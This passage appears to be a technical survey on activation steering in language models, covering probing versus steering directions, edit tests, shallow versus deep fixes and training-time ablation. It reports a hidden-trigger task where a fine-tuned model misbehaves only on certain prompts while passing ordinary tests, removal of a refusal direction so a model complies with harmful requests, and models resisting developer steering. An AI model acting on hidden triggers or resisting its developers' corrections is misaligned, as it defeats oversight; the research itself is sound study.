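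Separation can also look larger than it is when it is measured on the data used to fit a classifier. For behaviours that resisted steering, Braun found that the two groups overlapped along the difference in means, but a linear discriminant, a classifier that accounts for the spread of the data, separated them completely. He concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction one measures it along, but he fitted the discriminant to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured separation on the same activations. With fewer points than coordinates, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, even random ones. The d′ values from the discriminant and from the difference in means were also not significantly correlated across the datasets. Computing d′ along a fitted classifier on new examples would avoid overstating the separation in this way.

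### Fifty behaviours with no correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits and personality traits to deception and imitations of Marie Curie. For each one, they computed the difference in means at layer 15 from 200 examples, steered the model at various strengths, and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average rating was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the data are compatible with true correlations from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely for the separation they measured.

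The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. d′ divides the separation between two groups by the spread within each group, but Bas and Novak didn't do this. Two groups 10 units apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 20, and barely overlap if it is 1. It is also unclear whether Bas and Novak measured separation in activations or in the judge's ratings of the examples used to build the vector, because different passages describe it differently.

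The choice of measure can't explain everything, because in Braun's data the raw differences were also larger for the behaviours that responded best. The studies also measured success differently. Braun recorded the change from the unsteered model on a choice between two tokens, while Bas and Novak used the final rating of free text, which can be high for a behaviour the model already shows even if the vector has no effect. Ratings rose with the strength of the edit, peaked and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. A long vector reaches and passes the peak at a lower multiplier, which could cancel the advantage it had in Braun's tests.

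In the 50-behaviour study, the type of behaviour predicted steering success better than the geometry did. The table compares steering with asking the same model to role-play the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Average rating, steering | Average rating, prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
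| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. This agrees with the failure of fixed vectors on medical questions, but it is still a rough rule for choosing edits. Their earlier sweep over steering strengths found character types among the easiest behaviours to induce and personality traits harder, which is difficult to reconcile with the table. Steering also cut average coherence from about 88 to 49.3, so even the high ratings came from degraded answers. Every experiment added a behaviour, so the ratings are weak evidence about removal.

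### Directions for reading and for steering

Prediction from readability would be safe if the direction that best detects a property were also the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a classifier and the difference in means δ:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

Here Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is the difference in means. As λ shrinks, w gives more weight to coordinates where examples from the same group vary little, which makes it a better classifier. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate.

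Researchers tested directions for truthfulness and review sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger pushes along a direction usually have larger effects, so the researchers compared directions at equal side effects by scaling each push until it changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

Classification worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the directions were much closer to the difference in means, which had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 cases. Choosing the direction with the highest AUROC would therefore nearly always have missed a better one for steering.

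For truthfulness, steering along the best classifier's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means, but for sentiment it did about as well. A direction between the two seemed to beat the difference in means on sentiment by 27% to 56%, but the gain disappeared in two of the three models when the texts used to build the direction matched those used for steering. The two directions differ for the same reason as in the skin-lesion networks, where a classifier's weights also cancelled unrelated variation.

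Detection also transfers between models better than steering does. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions. The transferred classifiers kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own classifier. The transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the classifier in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral ones.

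Steering can work even when a reading test doesn't find the correct answer in the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without instructions or examples. For example, the vector for antonyms is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of antonyms minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models. To check whether the correct answer was readable before steering, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activations at each earlier layer, and looked for the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

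In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer wasn't readable with the lens, counting any accuracy above 10% as success. In 3 others, the answer was readable but steering failed. The paper also states that steering was at least as accurate as the lens in every combination, which contradicts those 3 results. A small nonlinear classifier could find the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so the lens had missed information that was present. In the other 5, no method that Nadaf tried could find it.

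Steering can work at layers where the lens can't read the answer because the lens tests for the answer itself, such as "cold", while the vector conveys the task, "give the opposite". Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, presumably because the layers in between compute them. A classifier for the task might have easily detected it at layer 5. The result shows that a test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that a vector can work when the activations contain no trace of what it changes.

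Nadaf found a much simpler predictor, the model's accuracy on a task without any steering or examples. It correlated with the accuracy of steering at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. The vectors seem to bring out abilities that the model already has. Similarity between vectors was a much weaker predictor. When Nadaf built a vector from one wording of a task and applied it to another, the cosine between the two wordings' vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variation in success beyond what the task itself explained. An earlier study of three tasks had reported a correlation of −0.572 between cosine and transfer, but with 12 tasks the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13.

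### An order of tests for a new behaviour

None of these measures can establish whether an edit will work, so a developer has to try it. Suppose a customer-service model often apologises when nothing has gone wrong. A useful test would also include replies to real mistakes, where the edited model should still apologise.

The first test is whether the edit transfers to held-out examples, because an edit that fails it needs no further testing. The developer might build the direction from questions about deliveries and apply the edit to questions about bills, with a different system prompt. Measuring d′ on the new questions takes less compute and may reveal that the direction only detects the word "parcel". A low d′ doesn't rule out the edit, since the best steering directions in Sadeghi and Becker's tests were often mediocre classifiers. Measuring the cosine similarity between the delivery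 direction and one built from questions about bills can't replace the transfer test either, because Nadaf found that cosine similarity was a poor predictor of transfer.

The next test compares the chosen direction with random directions of the same size at the same layer. Srivastav (2026) got a clear result in *Steering the Language Axis*. Steering Qwen3.5-2B from English to Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in its output from zero to 99.4%, while random vectors of equal length raised it to 2.7%. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random vectors also caused some drift between languages, so a control result from one layer or model can't be assumed to hold for another. The number of random directions also matters, because a chosen direction that is no better than random would still beat all 19 of 19 random directions one time in 20. Sadeghi and Becker used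 a stricter version of the test, which scales every direction to have the same side effect on neutral text.

The developer should then try both addition and removal, because a direction that produces apologies when added may do little when removed. In Srivastav's experiments, Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts normally contained 89.0% Chinese characters. Removing the language direction at early or middle layers changed nothing, but removing it at the last layer cut the figure to 17.6%, and the model fell back on English. The earlier removals presumably failed because later layers can restore the signal from the rest of the prompt. If removal fails for apologies, the developer could repeat it at a later layer or at every layer before concluding that the direction doesn't matter.

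Someone also has to read the output. Steering Qwen towards Chinese at its last layer produced almost entirely Chinese text, but most of it collapsed into repetition. Counting Chinese characters alone would have made the edit look successful.

The fourth test measures the effect on each input. Suppose the model apologises needlessly in 80 of 200 replies before the edit and in 60 after it. The edit may have corrected 20 replies and spoiled none, or corrected 50 and spoiled 30 others. The second case would suggest that the vector pushes different requests in opposite directions, as Braun found for many questions. A stronger edit would then make some replies worse.

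It also helps to record how consistently the unedited model gives each answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions and sorted the errors by how often the model repeated the same wrong answer in five more attempts. Among errors repeated at most twice, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Among errors repeated at least four times, they rose by 5, 4 and 2 points. Strong enough random vectors also affected the uncertain answers more. An edit can therefore look effective on average because many of the test cases were already close to changing. For apologies, the developer could sample several replies to each prompt before the edit and report the results for habitual and occasional apologies separately.

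The last test measures the damage to deserved apologies, and it needs a limit fixed in advance. The size of the limit matters, because the cue experiments that required 90% of sound answers to survive restored at most a fifth of the wrong ones. To estimate what a general reluctance to apologise would do, suppose the edit lowers needless apologies from 40% to 10% of the relevant replies. This divides the odds of an apology by six, from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 9. If the model used to apologise for 90% of real mistakes, the same reduction in odds would leave about 60%, assuming that the replies within each group had similar odds to begin with. An edit that leaves deserved apologies at 85% is therefore suppressing needless apologies more strongly than deserved ones. If deserved apologies fall to 60% or lower, the direction probably represents apologising in general, and a new direction built by contrasting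 needless apologies with deserved ones is a better next step than a stronger edit.

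## Shallow and deep fixes

Even an edit that passes all of these tests doesn't show how deeply the model learned the behaviour. Training may have done more than add the behaviour superficially, even if deleting one direction removes it, so a small correction may not be enough. A shallow fix stops the model from expressing a behaviour but leaves the underlying computation in place, so the behaviour may return when someone changes the prompts, the task or the weights. A deep fix prevents the behaviour from returning by changing what the model has learned.

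Fein and colleagues draw a milder conclusion about how a reward model represents its biases. They say that linear directions can capture the simple features behind the biases that respond to projection, but they don't claim that these biases are strictly linear. They attribute the resistant biases to entangled factors that depend on context.

### What a single direction shows

Every choice between two tokens comes down to one direction at the end of a language model, however hard the choice was. If h is the last activation, and e₊ and e₋ are the rows of the final matrix for "Yes" and "No", then

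log P(Yes) − log P(No) = h·(e₊ − e₋).

Deleting the direction e₊ − e₋ makes the two words equally likely. The edit works equally well whether the user asked if 7 is odd or if a forty-page proof contains an error. Checking the proof takes far more computation, but the network expresses both answers along the same direction.

A direction in a middle layer can also carry the result of earlier computation. Before refusing to help someone poison a colleague, a model has to process what the request means, and the refusal direction may only pass on the outcome. Since models seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, an edited model may still represent the request as harmful while complying with it. In that case, refusal is easy to remove even though identifying harmful requests takes complex computation.

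A failed edit is just as hard to interpret, because a better edit may well remove the behaviour. When Wang and Veitch replaced a difference-in-means vector with a trained linear edit at the same attention heads, results on common misconceptions improved greatly.

An edit can even succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and traces it to two directions. One is a "disconnected" direction, along which activations differ between inputs without affecting later layers. The other is a "dormant" direction, which can affect later layers, but activations have the same value along it on every input.

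Suppose the direction (1, 0) is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output, and (0, 1) is dormant, meaning it can affect the output but doesn't in ordinary use. One kind of prompt is at (1, 0) and another is at (−1, 0). If an editor replaces the second prompt's component along (1, 1) with the first prompt's, the second prompt moves to (0, 1). Its dormant coordinate now has a value that it never takes in ordinary use, and this affects the later layers. Projecting out (1, 1) has a similar effect, moving (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). Both edits change the output, even though the difference between the two prompts never affected it before.

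*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the argument. The risk is greatest for methods that search for whichever subspace most changes the output, such as the one Nguyen and Tan used on hiring decisions. A difference in means has no component along a direction in which all the examples have the same value, so it can't fail in this way on the data used to compute it.

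### Training that acts like an added vector

Finding a single direction for a behaviour would be stronger evidence that the model learned it shallowly if training itself worked by adding a vector, and in some cases it nearly does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuned models that apply what they learned far beyond the training examples. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to pick the risky option in invented scenarios that never labelled it as risky, and could then identify itself as risk-seeking. In other tasks, it had to name a city from its distances to other cities, or describe a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

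Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix alongside them. Such a matrix can add a different vector to every activation. They trained one at a single layer and recorded what it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value. This falls slightly short of showing that the matrix added a constant vector, because the added vectors could still differ in length or point in opposite directions.

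In a stronger test, Wang and colleagues replaced the matrix with a constant vector. Vectors extracted from the matrix worked in early layers of the function task, though less reliably than the matrix itself. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on every task except one, which involved a hidden trigger. For the cities and functions, the vector was added only at the tokens of the codename that stood for the city or function, so the edit's direction was constant but its position depended on where the codename appeared.

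In the trigger task, the model had to take risks when the prompt contained a certain trigger and avoid them otherwise. Neither method taught it to report that it had a trigger. But a vector added to the last token of every prompt produced the conditional behaviour on almost all new examples of the kind used in training. The vector seems to change the queries that later attention layers compute at the last token and compare with the rest of the prompt. Adding the same vector to every prompt can therefore cause misbehaviour on only some of them, which helps explain how a fine-tuned model could pass ordinary tests but misbehave on prompts similar to its training data.

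The evidence comes from one model and from small matrices at well-chosen layers, where vector-like solutions are most likely. Full fine-tuning may work differently. Retraining with different random seeds also gave vectors with fairly low cosine similarity, so the same trait may lie along different directions in two models. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of extraction to recover fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector.

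### Reasoning from a few vectors

Reinforcement learning on mathematics looks like a much harder case, because it raises scores on problems that take many steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only one vector per layer. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before training, after full training and after training only the vectors. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

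| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 / 78.9 / 73.8 | 1.5 / 44.5 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 / 86.5 / 79.9 | 28.7 / 70.4 / 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 / 76.5 / 70.4 | 0.8 / 27.4 / 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 / 87.2 / 87.2 | 32.5 / 52.4 / 50.8 |

The vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gain from full training. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models could already reason and that training only drew out the ability. They state the assumption behind this, which is that a vector can amplify what a network contains but can't create anything new. Part of the gain probably also came from better formatting, because the reward counted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular marker. A base model that scores 0.6% on grade-school problems may often have the right answer in the wrong format.

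*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a later study, shows how small the change can be. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at a single layer. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, and its main effect was to make answers begin with the word "To". Starting answers with "To" without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The last-layer vector did much less in Llama, though starting answers with "Step" helped there too.

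Starting a response with "To" is about as shallow as a learned change can be, although the mathematics that follows isn't shallow. A vector added one layer earlier in the same Qwen model, so that it still passed through the final layer, produced a larger improvement and worked mostly through that layer's nonlinear block, so the same improvement can have different causes at different layers.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one vector per chosen layer to imitate a copy of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning. On most of their tasks, which covered mathematics, science, code and following instructions, the vectors recovered over 85% of the copy's gain relative to the original model. The vectors did much worse when the model they imitated had been trained in some other way, or when they were placed close to the output.

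At four late layers, letting the vector's strength vary by token repaired much of the loss, but a constant vector with the same number of parameters did not. Cai and colleagues suggest that an early vector works because the many nonlinear layers after it can adapt its fixed effect to the context. If so, the edit is small because later layers do the adapting, and its size is a poor guide to how complicated the resulting behaviour is.

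They also trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% on science questions with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, but neither matched the originals. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. But if eight perpendicular directions can each produce a behaviour, deleting one of them may not remove it, even from a model that acquired the behaviour along that direction.

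### Preference training as a shift

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO amounts to adding a vector to the model's activations. They trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO and averaged the resulting change in its final-layer activations. This average had a cosine similarity in the high 0.9s with the change on most held-out prompts. Subtracting it from the trained model's activations almost restored the model's original behaviour.

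Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe, but their measurements support a narrower claim. If DPO changes the final-layer activations in nearly the same way on every prompt, subtracting the average change must nearly restore the old activations, so the reversal adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarities. A final-layer measurement also can't show whether earlier layers changed, and none of the experiments measures belief.

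Their theoretical argument starts from the formula for "Yes" and "No" above, which holds for any model with an ordinary output layer, however it was trained. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the formula covers only a single next-token comparison and that anything beyond this relies on a local approximation. Two whole answers differ in many tokens, and each pair of tokens has its own direction.

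Better evidence of a shallow fix comes from GPT-2, an older and smaller model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) identified weight vectors in it that promote toxic words, then reduced the model's toxicity with DPO. Afterwards, those vectors had barely changed and could still elicit toxic text, so the part of the network that produces the behaviour was intact. The small change in the weights would not by itself have proved that the fix was shallow, because every other weight had barely changed either, and the behaviour had still improved.

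Other evidence on preference training is mixed or thin. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) computed the difference in means between preferred and rejected answers for Gemma-2-2B, and adding it cut a measure of preference error from 6.99 to 5.39. The paper argues that no fixed vector can express preferences that depend on context. That may be right, but a trained vector could have done better than the difference in means. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) reports that four components of a tuned model's activations reproduce nearly all the effect of tuning. He used one pair of 1-billion-parameter models and 80 pairs of answers. He also describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so his experiment hardly tests preference training.

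### Compensation by later layers

A behaviour can return within a single run of the model. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues disabled individual attention layers in a language model and found that later layers partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda reported the same effect in individual attention heads across several families of models. The compensation was incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot.

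Self-repair doesn't require a mechanism that detects damage. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to normalisation, the step that rescales an activation before the final matrix multiplies it. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and normalisation divides it by its length, 5, giving (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the sum of the two coordinates, it is 1.4. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, so normalisation gives (0, 1) and the score is 1.0. If normalisation had still divided by 5, the score would have been 0.8. Dividing by the new length therefore makes the drop in score a third smaller, 0.4 instead of 0.6.

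An edit that hardly affects the output may still have deleted something the model uses. This may partly explain why removing Qwen's language direction in early layers had no effect on its Chinese, while removing it at the last layer had a large effect. Projecting a direction out at every layer stops later layers from restoring it, but they could still produce the same behaviour along another direction.

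### Recovery in the text

Larger models occasionally break off and correct an answer that steering has pushed off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case Llama-3.3-70B began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

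Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they miss any answer that returns to the topic without one. They were also measured at a steering strength chosen to make first attempts poor but readable. Stronger steering produced repetitive text with little usable content to recover.

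Much of the self-correction comes from the model responding to the off-topic text rather than detecting the edit. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into an unsteered model, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

The improvement in relevance after a model corrects itself is harder to explain. Under steering, continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from something inside the model that counteracts the steering vector.

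Zeroing 26 dictionary features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track after any digression raised the rate to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this resistance to steering could protect a model from attackers but also interfere with steering by its developers.

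That warning goes beyond the paper's experiments, and the paper acknowledges this by listing safety-related steering as an open question. A lecture on body positions is an obvious mistake in an answer about probability, but a reply that flatters the user a little less contains nothing for the model to detect, so a vector against sycophancy might not trigger any recovery. Restarts seem more likely where the edit produces visibly strange text, or where the model is prompted to do what the edit suppresses.

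### Optimisation towards another bias

If a developer trains a chat model on an edited reward model, the chat model can learn to exploit the remaining biases. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of the answer, with four training runs at each setting.

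| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 41 |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed the same even with the penalty, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

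The 15-point loss on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, is more serious than the small rise in confidence. It is less clear that the training replaced one bias with another. The penalty was a fixed amount per token, not an estimate of how much the reward model favoured length, so it may have created a preference for short answers instead of cancelling the preference for long ones. The penalty was also not a linear edit to activations.

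A short calculation shows when substitution should happen. If β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies that model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length and confidence according to a joint normal distribution, and the reward adds g points per unit of length. Removing that term changes the average confidence after training by

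−g · Cov(length, confidence) / β.

Removing a reward for length can make the trained model more or less confident, depending on the starting model rather than the reward model. If the starting model hedges more in its longer answers, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and the edit makes the trained model more confident. The edit has the opposite effect if the starting model's longer answers are more confident.

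Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this claim by constructing four starting models for which the same reward model and the same edit lead to different outcomes: a clean success, a success that also increases another bias, a harmful substitution and an overcorrection. Every score computed on a fixed set of test answers is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to train a model on the edited reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then measure the biases the edit was not meant to change.

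They looked for this evidence in 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none reported enough of it. Five showed lower true quality in some setting. Twelve others reported better results after optimisation but didn't check whether other biases had grown. The missing checks could matter for sycophancy too. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore increase sycophancy, although the penalty experiment found no such increase.

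### Edits in the weights and during training

Writing an edit into the weights makes it permanent but no deeper. Adding a fixed vector after a layer is the same as changing that layer's constant term. To project out a direction p everywhere, a developer can replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, including the one that converts tokens to vectors, with

W′ = (I − ppᵀ)W,

and treat the constant terms in the same way. Everything written to the stream then has no component along p, so the network computes what it would have computed with a projection after every step. The edit costs nothing at run time, and nobody can switch it off by accident. But nothing stops further training from writing along p again. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses the same vectors for run-time steering and for changes to individual components of the network, which allows a direct comparison of the two.

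Edits during training are instead meant to stop the model from learning the behaviour. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that would otherwise instil the trait, then removes the vector before use. Because the vector pushes the model towards the trait during training, the weights need to change less to fit the data. Suppose the data favour a shift of 5 units towards the trait. If the vector supplies all 5, the weights learn none of the shift, and the model returns to normal when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 3, the weights learn the other 2. If it supplies 7, they learn −2, and the finished model is further from the trait than the original.

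Chen and colleagues report that the method limited the unwanted traits and did less harm to general ability than subtracting the vector after training. This is to be expected, because the finished model runs without any edit. The method needs a vector for the trait beforehand, so it doesn't protect against traits that nobody anticipated. It also doesn't change the content of the data, so a model fine-tuned on false medical claims could still learn them while keeping its usual character.

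Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes the unwanted directions during training instead of adding them. Let h′ = (I − ppᵀ)h be the edited activation and L the training loss. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂h = (I − ppᵀ) ∂L/∂h′.

The signal that reaches the earlier layers has no component along p, so training can't lower the loss by moving activations in that direction at that point in the network and has to fit the data some other way. After training, the developer switches the projection off. Casademunt and colleagues found the directions by interpreting the model's activations, without examples of misaligned answers. They tested the method on emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, and report about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers with no drop in performance on the training task.

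Even if the gradient along p is zero, changes made for other reasons can shift the component along p. The model might also learn the trait along a direction that the developer didn't delete, which is plausible because Cai and colleagues found eight perpendicular vectors for science questions. Their training method leaves activations unedited and removes only the backward signal's component in the subspace where activations vary most. They use it to keep reinforcement learning stable, and report stable training for 2,000 steps. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a steering vector at a different point in reinforcement learning, to adjust how training treats wrong answers.

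### When a shallow fix is enough

A shallow fix is enough if nothing will undo it or find a way around it. Suppose a company edits a reward model to remove length bias and uses it only to pick the best of a few drafts. If the company keeps the weights fixed and checks the choices on its own prompts, it has little reason to care whether the model still represents length. The same edit is riskier if the company then trains a chat model for thousands of steps on the edited scores, because training reinforces whatever still earns reward. If a model's weights are public, further training could undo an edit, and so could people who want the old behaviour back.

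Showing that a fix is deep requires evidence from training done after the fix. Good results on a fixed test set aren't enough, because *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that two networks can give identical outputs but respond completely differently to the next training step. For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the edited model from at least two different starting models, then reporting length, confidence, sycophancy and any change in the scale of the scores.

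If a chat model has been repaired to stop it flattering users, a developer could measure how easily the flattery comes back. The developer fine-tunes the repaired model, and a comparison model that never had the fault, on ordinary conversations that contain no flattery. If the repaired model starts to flatter again and the comparison model doesn't, the repair was shallow. A stricter test fine-tunes both on a small number of flattering replies. If the repaired model starts to flatter after 50 examples and the comparison model only after 2,000, much of the old computation was probably still there. The comparison is needed because any model trained on human writing can represent a flatterer, so some relearning would happen even after a perfect repair.

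Preventative steering and concept ablation would need this test as much as any other edit. Both keep a trait out while the data still favour it, so fine-tuning again on the same data without the edit should produce the trait. Changing the data removes the source of the trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses directions to find which data to change in DPO. It computes how a model's activations changed when it acquired an unwanted behaviour, then ranks the training pairs by how closely the difference between their preferred and rejected answers matches that change. Altering the highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour. The direction is used only to find the responsible examples, so the method could help even where subtracting the same direction from the finished model would damage it.
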